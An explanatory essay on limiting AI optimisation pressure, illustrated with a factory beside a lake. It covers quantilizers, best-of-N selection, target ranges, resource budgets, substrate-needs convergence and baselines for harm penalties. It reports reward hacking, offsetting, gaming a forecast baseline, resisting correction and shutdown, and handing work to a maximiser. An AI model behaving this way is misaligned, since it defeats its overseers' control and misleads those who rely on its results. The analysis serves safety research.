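A town that doesn't know how much phosphorus its lake can take can still limit how hard an AI system pushes for output. One reason to do so is that any measure of the lake's health can fail if the system searches through enough plans. Suppose an index badly overrates one plan in a million. A system that compares ten plans will almost certainly not encounter one of these, but a system that compares a hundred million will encounter about a hundred, and they will tend to rank near the top because the index overrates them. An index that overrates only one plan in a billion would fail in the same way if the search were a thousand times larger.

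The argument also applies to the deviation measure in an impact penalty and to a learned estimate of what people want, because a system that searches for high scores on either will find its errors. People can correct the errors they notice, but they have few chances to try again with a lake. Limiting the search reduces the danger from all of these errors, including those nobody has discovered.

### Choosing at random from ordinary behaviour

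Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a human operator might take, each weighted by how likely the operator is to take it. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective, then picks at random from the best fraction q. At q = 1, it imitates the operator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can only choose among actions the operator might take.

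Let D(a) be the probability that the operator takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 discards 99% of ordinary behaviour, so any action that remains becomes at most 100 times as likely as before. In general,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and therefore expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

Suppose harm runs from 0 for an untouched lake to 1 for a dead one, and the operator's choices in an ordinary week have an expected harm of 0.001. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody specifies what the harm is or which actions cause it. According to MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, she also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee on harm serves the objective better.

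Expected harm reaches the limit only if the most productive actions are also the most harmful. That is likely at the factory, where the best weeks for output may be those when somebody bypassed the treatment pond. The limit is also a multiple of the harm the operator already does. The method guards against strange behaviour, but much of the damage people do to lakes comes from ordinary behaviour. If harm accumulates, a perfect imitation of the operator, at 0.001 a week, would kill the lake in about 19 years, and a quantilizer at its limit would kill it in ten weeks.

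Ordinary behaviour can also include repairs that the objective does not record. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how this weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator does repairs worth 0.005 in 99 weeks out of 100 and damage worth 0.595 in the other week. The average harm is still 0.001 a week. But if the damaging week is also the most productive, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will copy it every time, causing harm of 0.595 a week instead of the 0.1 at most that the guarantee would otherwise allow. If neither the unrecorded good nor the unrecorded harm has a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

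A quantilizer that makes each decision separately can repeat an action far more often than the operator would. Suppose the operator bypasses the pond in one week out of 100, at random, and the lake can survive one bypass but not ten in a row. The probability that the operator would bypass the pond in ten given weeks in a row is 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that decides afresh each week would choose the bypass every time. If it chose among complete ten-week plans instead, the probability of ten bypasses would be at most 10⁻¹⁸. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* develops a version of the method that chooses whole policies for step-by-step problems. The designer then needs a distribution of ordinary ten-week plans, or ten-year plans if the harm is slow, and there are far fewer records of those than of single weeks.

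### How well softer choices have worked

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations where the reward was only a rough guide to the real task. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. In the others, a car was rewarded for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recordings of people playing.

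Quantilizers did better at the real task than the maximiser in all three simulations. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball, where quantilizers did not do best. So the tests give stronger support for staying close to human behaviour than for picking the best part of it.

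Developers of current models use a close relative called best-of-N, in which a model proposes N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be without selection, so N = 75 gives roughly the same guarantee as q = 1/75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the method on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. As N grows, the scoring program more often picks movements whose scores are too high. The paper also tests spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, with N fixed at 75. Without any selection, the models completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best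 for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

The designer therefore has to find the right degree of softness. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a well-chosen setting reaches the highest reward without the later decline. In those experiments, the researchers could see where the decline began because they used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The lake's designer has no comparable stand-in. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

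A quantilizer may also hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI argues that it will avoid this if doing so would be bizarre by the standards of ordinary behaviour. But engineers routinely install optimisation software in factories, so that protection looks weak here. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds another agent.

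### Aiming for a target range

Another way to reduce the pressure is to give the system a target instead of a maximum. Researchers call such an objective homeostatic, after the way a body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within a range. If the factory's target is 1,000 tonnes a week, a simple version is

R(x) = −(x − 1,000)²

where x is the week's output. Using the pond yields 1,000 tonnes and scores 0, while the bypass yields 1,001 and scores −1. The system no longer has a reason to damage the lake for one more tonne. But if using the pond held output to 990 tonnes and the bypass produced exactly 1,000, the pond would score −100 and the system would choose the bypass. A target removes the reason to do harm for the sake of excess, so the designer has to choose one that the factory can reach without harm.

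Uncertainty brings some of the pressure back. If pumps break down at random, a system that keeps trying to raise its chance of hitting 1,000 tonnes has a reason to keep adding spare pumps and stocks of raw material. A target range such as 950 to 1,050 tonnes helps, as does a rule that the system stop improving its odds once they reach 95%.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue such objectives over a long period. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four simple text-based tasks and ran ten trials of 100 steps. In one task, the model harvested a renewable resource. In two others, it had to keep one or two quantities near a target despite random fluctuations. The last had two unbounded goals with diminishing returns, so the model should have divided its effort between them.

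Both models mostly held a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, both models pushed one far past its target in some trials. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity within about ten units of its target of 100 but added more and more to the second, up to 325 units in a step, until it ended 10,978 units above its target. In another trial, the model kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before one began to climb. On the harvesting task, neither model settled into a steady, sustainable harvest.

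The task with diminishing returns limited the total harvest to 10 units a step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 toward the first goal from step 11 to the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. GPT-4o mini did much the same in a trial whose instructions included a hint about balance.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may teach models to add up rewards. If ten units of effort earn one point each, every way of dividing them between two goals scores 10, so neglecting one goal doesn't lower the total. If each goal instead earns the square root of the effort spent on it, an even split scores about 4.5 in total, while spending all ten units on one goal scores about 3.2. Other possible causes include a tendency to repeat recent actions, and the experiments don't separate them.

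The failures matter because the models seemed to understand the tasks and did well at first, so a short test would have missed them. But the paper shows selected failures without overall rates, and both models date from 2024, so it gives little idea of how often current models would fail. A designer can avoid some of the risk by putting the target in conventional control software, which does not drift from its instructions after 40 steps.

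### Hard budgets for resources

A limit outside the model's control also contains such failures. With 10 units a step, the two totals together could rise by only 1,000 in 100 steps, however badly the model divided the units. In the task without that limit, one quantity passed 10,000. A hard budget works the same way by fixing how much land, water or energy the system may use, or how much it may emit. A valve, a fuse or a contract enforces the limit, however good or bad the system's objective is.

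For the factory, the limits could be 5 hectares of land, plus 100 megawatt-hours of electricity and 40 kilograms of phosphorus a week. Meters can check electricity and phosphorus use within minutes. An energy or land budget also covers some harms that nobody has thought of, since clearing a forest or pumping a river dry takes space and energy to run machinery. Unlike a cap on a health measure, a budget does not require anyone to know the lake's condition from week to week.

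But budgets are still proxies. They limit the amount of pressure on the lake, while its health also depends on where, when and in what form that pressure arrives. Forty kilograms of phosphorus spread over a week may do less harm than the same amount released in one warm afternoon. Opening the bypass valve takes very little electricity, so no practical energy budget would prevent it. Such a budget can even make the bypass more attractive, because if the pond's pumps use 5 of the 100 megawatt-hours, bypassing the pond frees that electricity for production.

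Pressure can also move outside the budget. The factory could buy a part-finished chemical from a supplier upstream and leave the pollution there, or hire another AI system that has its own budget. Regulators would also need to count what suppliers and hired systems use. A budget that was safe for a less capable system may not be safe for a more capable one, which can do more good or harm with each megawatt-hour.

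### The argument for limiting optimisation itself

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) want to limit the system's capability. They start from two well-established claims. First, training never produces exactly the model that would best satisfy the objective, because the model's capacity and training data are limited and training stops before it finds the best solution. Second, even a perfect model would satisfy only the written objective, which approximates what its developer wants.

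The next step is less secure. Maier and colleagues draw on theorems, proved for particular families of probability distributions, about when further optimisation of a proxy starts to damage the true goal. This depends on whether extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme successes at the goal. Maier and colleagues consider it a plausible default for general-purpose AI that extreme errors are more common, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves open.

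They then assume instrumental convergence, the idea that continuing to run, gaining resources and avoiding correction are useful to systems with very different goals. Under that assumption, a strongly optimised system resists the people who try to correct it, and they eventually lose control. Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that such behaviour is inevitable. The lake is at risk either way, since a controller that never resists anyone could still kill the trout before people notice.

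Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can calculate in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or build models too small for further optimisation. Their argument is a good reason to have a limit, but without the true goal, developers can't determine how large the margin should be or whether a given model is already past the point where optimisation turns harmful.

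In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that the danger comes from competence. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, doing nothing else good or bad, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might change the world beyond recognition. They call a system's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

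Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if a highly capable system is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here v is the threshold, and ε is a small number close to the value that people can expect from a system with an arbitrary goal. For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable system could bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is low, the designer has to describe many good outcomes before one turns out to be achievable.

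If v = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bracket comes to about 4 bits, so the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because they treat each outcome as a full record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. Under the theorem, then, specifying the objective could be easy or hopeless, depending on values that nobody has measured for a lake.

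Marklund and colleagues' assumptions matter as much as their numbers. They assume that the system knows its world, that it finds the best policy for an objective that never changes, and that which outcomes are achievable is independent of which are good. Their basic theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a lake with 1,000 trout is good gives no information about a lake with 999. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but they argue that this hardly helps if similar outcomes are all achievable or all out of reach. That condition seems not to hold at the lake. No system could make every trout follow a path chosen in advance, but there are usually many ways to keep trout alive. If one of them is nearly always available, p for the whole group is close to 1 and the factor of a million disappears.

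Another theorem from Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' law, supports limits more directly. However little information the objective contains, some objective and some amount of optimisation together do better than acting without knowledge, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. This shows that a useful middle setting exists, but not how to find it. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the system keep learning what people want, but their theorems assume a fixed objective and so do not cover this.

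### Substrate-needs convergence

Some writers think that no limit would work for long. Forrest Landry developed the theory of substrate-needs convergence, and Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have explained and extended it. Here "substrate" means the machines' own hardware, not the lake. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that forms a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, without people to make its parts or supply its power. The theory holds that evolutionary pressure will gradually shape such a system to expand until the Earth is uninhabitable for living things, and that nobody can build one that avoids this. Its proponents conclude that people should not build AGI.

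The argument assumes the self-sufficient ecosystem without showing that anyone will build it. The next step is that machines need different conditions from living things. Hardware can tolerate temperatures and pressures that would kill people, and it does not need clean water in a lake. Ordinary physics supports this step well.

The theory's next step is that selection acts on the machines' parts. The parts vary and affect their surroundings in many ways, and those whose effects help them survive and multiply become more common, whether or not any system planned it. Proponents argue for this by analogy with biological evolution. They also argue that restraint would have to be almost universal, because a few parts that kept expanding would be enough to crowd out life. But selection requires differences that survive copying, and engineers can copy software with very few errors and check each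 copy against the original. Proponents assume that enough differences will get through anyway, and they don't estimate how fast these would build up.

To keep the machines safe, a built-in system would have to detect their effects on the world, predict the consequences and correct them. According to the theory, machines alter their surroundings in more ways than any such feedback loop can detect and correct, so the effects that favour the machines will eventually override whatever goals people gave them. *Lenses of Control* calls these limits to control the crux, and presents the theory as an extension of instrumental convergence. Its proponents argue for this claim in words and have not derived it from measured quantities.

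If the step is right, it also counts against every way of coupling an AI system to a substrate-health proxy, since a coupling is a feedback loop. Critics can reply that a loop doesn't need to follow every effect, since a single oxygen reading can reflect many causes that nobody listed. Defenders of the theory can point to the mussel, which may disappear without changing any reading. The two sides disagree about whether the effects that threaten life eventually show up in something people or machines can measure, and neither has shown that it is right.

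A critic gives another reply in the discussion of *The Control Problem*, an essay arguing for the theory. The critic agrees that containing an ever more intelligent AI would probably fail, but expects a well-aligned one to keep steering the world towards good outcomes without containment. The critic also expects one AI system to become dominant, which would leave fewer rivals for selection to act on. Defenders would answer that even a single system consists of many parts that keep changing. They reply to the suggestion that the machines might leave for space by saying that some would stay behind, and that those would be enough.

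In his summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true, though he reports becoming less sceptical as he came to understand it. The argument deserves less weight than the theorems on limited optimisation because several of its steps lack even a rough estimate. It also does not directly apply to the factory, where people still make the pumps and can turn off the power.

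### What the limits cost in useful work

The performance lost by using a quantilizer is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose the operator's weekly output is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 tonnes and a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, and the expected harm is again 0.001 a week.

| q | Average output, tonnes | Most expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1,018 | 0.01 |
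| 0.01 | 1,027 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,034 | 1 |

Going from imitation to the best tenth gains 18 tonnes. The next two steps gain only 9 and 7 tonnes, while the harm that the guarantee permits grows tenfold each time. Choosing a larger, more cautious q therefore loses little output. The larger loss is that a quantilizer that copies ordinary operators would never choose a process that nobody has tried, even if it could make 1,500 tonnes and no phosphorus.

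A target gives up only the output above it. If the town needs 1,000 tonnes a week, a target of 1,000 gives up little of value to the town, though the extra output would be worth something to a company paid by the tonne. A tighter budget gives up more, and it can also block useful work. The 100-megawatt-hour limit might prevent the factory from running a better water treatment plant, so it makes sense to give repair and treatment their own allowance. Stopping a model's training early gives up whatever the model would have learned, which might include how to make the product without polluting the lake. Substrate-needs convergence would require the greatest sacrifice, because it would give up everything that AGI might do.

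At the factory, a target of 1,000 tonnes and a budget of 40 kilograms of phosphorus cost little and work well together. If the factory can reach the target within the budget, the system gains nothing by evading the limit or making the lake look healthier than it is. People can then use a rough survey of the lake to revise the budget each year, with less risk that the system has distorted the result. But the factory's owner still earns more from every extra tonne, and so has a reason to press for a higher target and a looser budget.

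## Compared with what: the choice of baseline

The yearly survey that people use to revise the phosphorus budget measures the lake's condition, but not the factory's effect on it. If the trout catch falls from 800 to 700 in a dry summer, the factory may have killed a hundred fish or none, or it may have saved some by keeping its aerators running. To tell which, someone has to estimate how many trout there would have been without the factory's influence.

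An impact penalty includes a comparison with a baseline in its formula. The other approaches make one implicitly. Karr's index scores a stream against similar streams with little disturbance, a system that asks permission treats the present state as needing no justification, and a quantilizer's guarantee limits harm to a multiple of what its operator would have done.

### Harm as a comparison

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms somebody if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a measure. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a system that evaluates only outcomes would rate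 them equally. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for the first.

The harm done by action a in circumstances x with outcome y is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is a default action, y* is an outcome it might have had in the same case, and U is how well off the person is. The sum runs over all possible y*. Because only shortfalls count, a gain in one possible case does not cancel a loss in another. A system designed to avoid harm then maximises U − λh.

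This separates what the system causes from what would have happened anyway. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with a very uncertain return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, and with a strong enough penalty it cancels the investment, because it treats every market swing as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return. A factory controller penalised for every swing in the lake's level would, like the first assistant, treat changes it didn't cause as its own doing.

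Richens and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, for any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the objective favour needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains. An oxygen reading is an objective of this kind. The theorem does not show that a lake is likely to undergo such a change.

To use the measure, a designer needs a causal model of the lake, a scale for how well off people are, and a default action. The default often determines whether the measure finds harm. Richens and colleagues find harm when a doctor withholds a treatment that the guidelines require, because the default is to treat, but not when a passer-by with no duty of care withholds it, because the default is not to treat. For the factory, the default could be staying closed or obeying its permit. If the default is obeying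 the permit, a factory that does so causes no harm by definition, even if the permit allows enough phosphorus to kill the trout.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to default actions for this reason. A doctor who follows the guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergy. They use a default level of well-being, d, instead. An event harms somebody if two conditions hold:

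- the outcome is worse than d
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A waiter who gets no tip has therefore been harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't, even though the causes and the money are the same in both places.

Their definition of causation also covers harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose the factory poisons the trout on Monday, and slurry from a farm would have killed them on Tuesday. By Wednesday the trout are dead with or without the factory, so comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the slurry killed no trout, since they were already dead, and ask what would have happened without the poison. The trout would have lived, so the factory harmed them. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out the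 factory's effect on what the slurry did. This matters for a lake with several polluters, because otherwise each could argue that the others would have killed the trout anyway.

Comparing outcomes with a default level can miss harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a theft victim who is reimbursed by a colleague. The victim ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft does not count as harm. Likewise, if the factory kills a hundred trout and the town restocks the lake, the catch returns to its default level and the factory appears harmless. The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid hitting a stationary car. If those are the only options, the car has prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted the driver, and he is right that he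 could have swerved safely, then avoiding the collision does not excuse the injury.

Neither paper offers a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues think their definition should make disagreement about the default explicit, and it does, but a designer still has to choose one value.

### Penalising the rate of harm

Both accounts judge particular events. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison into training, where a system has to make many decisions in sequence. They subtract a penalty for the probability that an action turns out worse than a reference action:

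R(a) = Y(a) − β · P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Y(a) is the outcome of the chosen action, Y(a′) is the outcome the reference action would have produced in the same case, and β is the penalty weight. The main version of the method counts how often harm occurs, not its size.

Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same case, so the method needs an assumption about how closely they are correlated. Suppose a new treatment process leaves the lake one point healthier on average than the old one. Suppose also that results under each process follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points. If the two results are uncorrelated, the new process does worse in 36% of cases. At a correlation of 0.9 it does worse in 13%, and at a perfect correlation it never does. Li and colleagues say the correlation cannot be determined from data and recommend trying a range of values.

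They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with one group of drug combinations as the reference. A policy trained only on outcomes had an estimated harm rate of 27%. The penalty cut this to between 7 and 13%, depending on β and the assumed correlation, and lowered the estimated outcome by 6 to 19%. These harm rates come from the method's own model of what the reference treatment would have done, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.

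The method learns from thousands of comparable patients, but the lake is a single case. A designer could pool records from many lakes, but would then have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of process and its result.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Researchers who study side effects use the baseline to filter out changes that the system did not cause, and have mostly avoided deciding what anyone is entitled to. They have tried three versions of the baseline.

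The simplest baseline is the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues noted that it gives the system a reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a test in which a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. The agent gets no reward for touching the dish, but an agent penalised for making the starting state unreachable took it off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat the sushi, which is irreversible. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a later summary of DeepMind's work, reports that relative reachability and attainable utility penalties caused the same interference when they used the starting state as the baseline. The reversibility penalty did not cause interference in those later tests, but only because it was always at its maximum, as in the box puzzle, so touching the dish could not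 reduce it. A factory controller with this baseline might pump water into the lake every dry summer or keep out a returning species of fish.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had done nothing from the start. The sushi would then have reached the customer, so the agent has no reason to stop it. This baseline causes problems when the task is to prevent something. In a second version of the test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. An agent with a simple penalty for distance from this baseline took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, which researchers call offsetting. It did this because the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation.

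Lindner and colleagues trace it to the way designers write rewards. Designers reward the completion of a task but leave out its consequences, which are often the reason for the task. Suppose the factory's controller earns a bonus for catching a chemical spill from upstream before it reaches the trout. The trout would have died if the controller had done nothing, so once it has the bonus, it can lower its penalty by releasing the spill.

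The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Once the controller has caught the spill, doing nothing leaves it caught, so the living trout no longer count as a deviation.

But some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues give an example from the work on future tasks, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the agent should close it. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

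The factory has a similar case. Suppose the controller has to open the bypass valve briefly to clear a blocked pipe, and leaving it open would kill eight trout. To catch such delayed effects, the stepwise method simulates what follows if the system opens the valve and then does nothing more, so opening the valve adds a penalty of 8. If the penalty counts only losses, closing the valve leaves the total unchanged. If it also counts gains, as attainable utility preservation does, closing the valve adds another 8, because the trout are now better off than if the controller had left it open. A controller that closes the valve then has a total penalty of 16, while one that leaves it open has 8. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the controller ends with no penalty if it closes the valve and 8 if it doesn't. That baseline therefore gives the right incentive for the valve, although it gives the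 wrong one for the spill.

Another odd result is that the simulation evaluates a jump as though the agent could not prepare to land, because it assumes that the system does nothing after its next action.

One proposed fix keeps the ordinary inaction baseline and rewards the agent for as long as its task stays completed, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest instead using a causal graph to decide which effects the agent is allowed to undo. It could undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, but not what follows from reaching the goal, such as an intact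 vase. This works for the spill and the valve, but it needs a reliable graph and a distinct goal. In 2021 they considered the general problem unsolved.

### When doing nothing is unsafe or unpredictable

Unlike a cleaning robot, a car on a motorway can't safely stop where it is, so Lindner and colleagues warn that inaction is a poor baseline for any system with continuous control. If the factory's controller does nothing during a storm, the treatment pond overflows into the lake. The stepwise baseline then includes the overflow, and if the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the controller is penalized for preventing it. Measuring inaction from an earlier moment doesn't necessarily help, since a system may take over a car that is already moving.

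The designer can replace inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts consider safe, such as an orderly shutdown that keeps the pond's pumps running. Working out such a policy takes time and is not always feasible. The baseline also depends on whether the system sits idle or was never installed. The pond overflows if the controller sits idle, whereas a human operator would have opened the sluice if there were no controller. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes these cases by giving the world without an agent its own rules for how one state leads to the next.

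A lake poses another difficulty because small disturbances can grow. Suppose the lake has an algal bloom in the last week of July, but without the factory the bloom would have come in the second week of August. Comparing the two cases week by week shows a large deviation in both weeks, although the factory may only have changed the timing through some trivial disturbance. Any other action would have shifted the bloom too, so harmless and harmful actions alike would be penalized.

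Comparing probabilities, as Lindner and colleagues suggested for chaotic environments, would avoid this. The penalty would depend on how much the probability distribution over states given the system's actions differs from the distribution given the baseline's actions, with both averaged over the weather and everything else the system does not control. If a summer bloom has a 30% probability with or without the factory, its timing in a particular year does not affect the penalty. If the factory raises the probability to 45%, the penalty reflects the extra 15 percentage points.

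This comparison loses the distinction Richens and colleagues wanted. Their two treatments leave the same share of patients alive, so they are equally far from no treatment, although only one of them kills people who would have lived. That loss is serious for patients but easier to accept for one lake, because nobody can work out what the same summer's weather would have done without the factory, while a model can estimate how often blooms occur. The estimate still depends on the model, so any error in the model carries over into the penalty.

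### A lake that is already declining

All these methods start from the lake's condition when the system begins operating. Suppose the lake scored 100 on a health index in 1950, scores 60 today and loses two points a year to farm run-off. A new factory treats some of the run-off along with its own waste, and in ten years the lake scores 50, when it would have scored 40 without the factory. The town also has a plan, not yet funded, that would have restored the lake to 80.

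| Baseline | Lake in ten years under the baseline | Factory's score |
|---|---|---|
| The lake of 1950 | 100 | −50 |
| The present trend | 40 | +10 |
| A restored lake | 80 | −30 |

The same conduct can earn a large penalty, a reward or a moderate penalty, depending on the baseline. The trend is a prediction, and comparing the lake with it shows what the factory changed. Using the restored lake as the baseline implies a claim about what people are owed, much like the expected tip. The lake of 1950 can serve as a record of what has been lost, but it would be unfair to penalize the new factory for losses from before it was built.

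Changing the baseline changes these scores, but it does not always change what the system does. Suppose the system can also bypass the pond, which makes more product and leaves the lake at 40. If the penalty is the shortfall from the baseline, treatment is penalized 50 points and the bypass 60 when the baseline is the 1950 lake, and 30 and 40 when it is the restored lake. The bypass penalty is ten points higher in both cases, so the two baselines deter it equally. With the trend as the baseline, neither option is penalized, so the system chooses the bypass because it makes more product. If the penalty is for any difference from the trend, treatment is penalized ten points and the bypass none, which gives the system an incentive to let the lake decline.

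A floor, which requires that the lake not fall below the baseline, gives different results again. It rules out all of the factory's options if the baseline is the 1950 lake or the restored lake, and allows all of them if the baseline is the trend.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* draws the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value people can expect from the present state if nobody deploys the agent. For this lake, that baseline is the declining trend, so the factory counts as beneficial. To grade how bad a detrimental outcome is, the paper adds a second reference, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the declining lake is worth 40 and the second reference is worth 5, a fall to 38 covers about 6% of the distance between them and a fall to 10 covers about 86%, so the scale distinguishes a setback from a disaster. But the scale shrinks as the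 lake declines, because there is less value left to lose.

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses from there, so the standard fell as the stocks shrank. A designer who calibrates the lake's index on the last ten years of buoy readings does the same thing, and a trend baseline shifts in the same way whenever somebody updates it. If the factory has polluted the lake for 30 years, its past discharges are also part of the trend, so continuing them would count as no effect.

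### Avoided loss and forest credits

For decades, conservationists have had to estimate what would have happened without their work, and money has depended on those estimates. *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey, Visconti and colleagues, 2021) defines the impact of a protected area as the loss it avoids plus the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without protection. The amount of area protected is a poor guide to impact, because governments often protect land that is too steep, dry or remote for anyone to clear.

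Suppose a government can protect either 1,000 square kilometres of remote mountain forest, of which 1% would otherwise be cleared, or 100 square kilometres beside a new road, of which 40% would be. The mountain reserve is ten times larger but would save only 10 square kilometres of forest, while the roadside reserve would save 40. A system rewarded for protected area would choose the mountains. It would report the protected area correctly, but 40 square kilometres of forest beside the road would be cleared.

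Rewarding avoided loss directly fixes the ranking but makes the reward depend on a forecast. Forest carbon credits show what can follow. A project that protects a forest sells credits for

(expected deforestation − observed deforestation) × carbon per hectare

Satellite images can be used to check the observed forest loss, but not the expected loss, which is what would have happened without the project. Under the older rules, the expected figure usually came from the project's developer, who could sell more credits if it was high. Suppose a developer predicts the loss of 1,000 hectares, the project loses 280, and similar unprotected forests lose 300. The project earns credits for 720 hectares but has saved about 20.

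Thales West and colleagues tested such forecasts in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They examined 26 project sites in six countries and compared each with a weighted mix of unprotected areas that resembled it before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough public information, the developers' baselines implied 89 million credits, but only 5.4 million, or 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

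Edward Mitchard and others disputed these results, partly because they considered the forest data and comparison areas unsuitable. The exact share is uncertain because both sides have to estimate how much forest would have been lost without the projects. Later work also suggests that most of the credits did not represent real reductions. In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues combined studies of many kinds of carbon project and estimated that about a quarter of the credits for avoided deforestation did, four times the 2023 figure.

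An AI system rewarded for improvement over its own forecast would have the same incentive as a carbon project developer, because it could increase its reward by predicting a worse future for the lake instead of making the lake healthier. The obvious precaution is to have someone who doesn't profit from the forecast make it. Verra, the largest registry of carbon credits, moved in this direction in 2023 with a method that has Verra supply the deforestation baseline itself.

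Comparison areas offer a further check by showing afterwards what happened in places without the project. A town could compare its lake with a dozen similar lakes that have no factory. Such comparisons are harder for larger substrates, and impossible for the biosphere, because there is no second Earth without the AI system.

### What a defensible baseline must state

"Compared with no factory" is too vague a baseline to defend. A usable baseline would be the lake's expected condition over the next ten years if the factory shut down safely today and kept its treatment pumps running, farms carried on under present rules, and the weather varied as it did over the past 30 years. Someone independent of the factory would publish this forecast and its range of error before the system starts, then check it against similar lakes every few years. Each of these details can change the verdict, so leaving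 one out lets somebody fill it in later to suit themselves.

The designer also has to state whether the baseline is a prediction or an entitlement. A prediction is right for working out what the factory caused, but it is a poor standard of protection for a declining lake because it permits the decline. The designer can use the prediction to measure the factory's effect and set a separate floor that does not change with the trend. If the lake will fall below the floor whatever the factory does, the rule should require the option that leaves the lake healthiest, so that the system still has a permitted action. People should be free to raise the floor as the lake recovers, but lowering it should require a public decision that records the lake's condition in 1950 alongside the new floor.

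## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect measure

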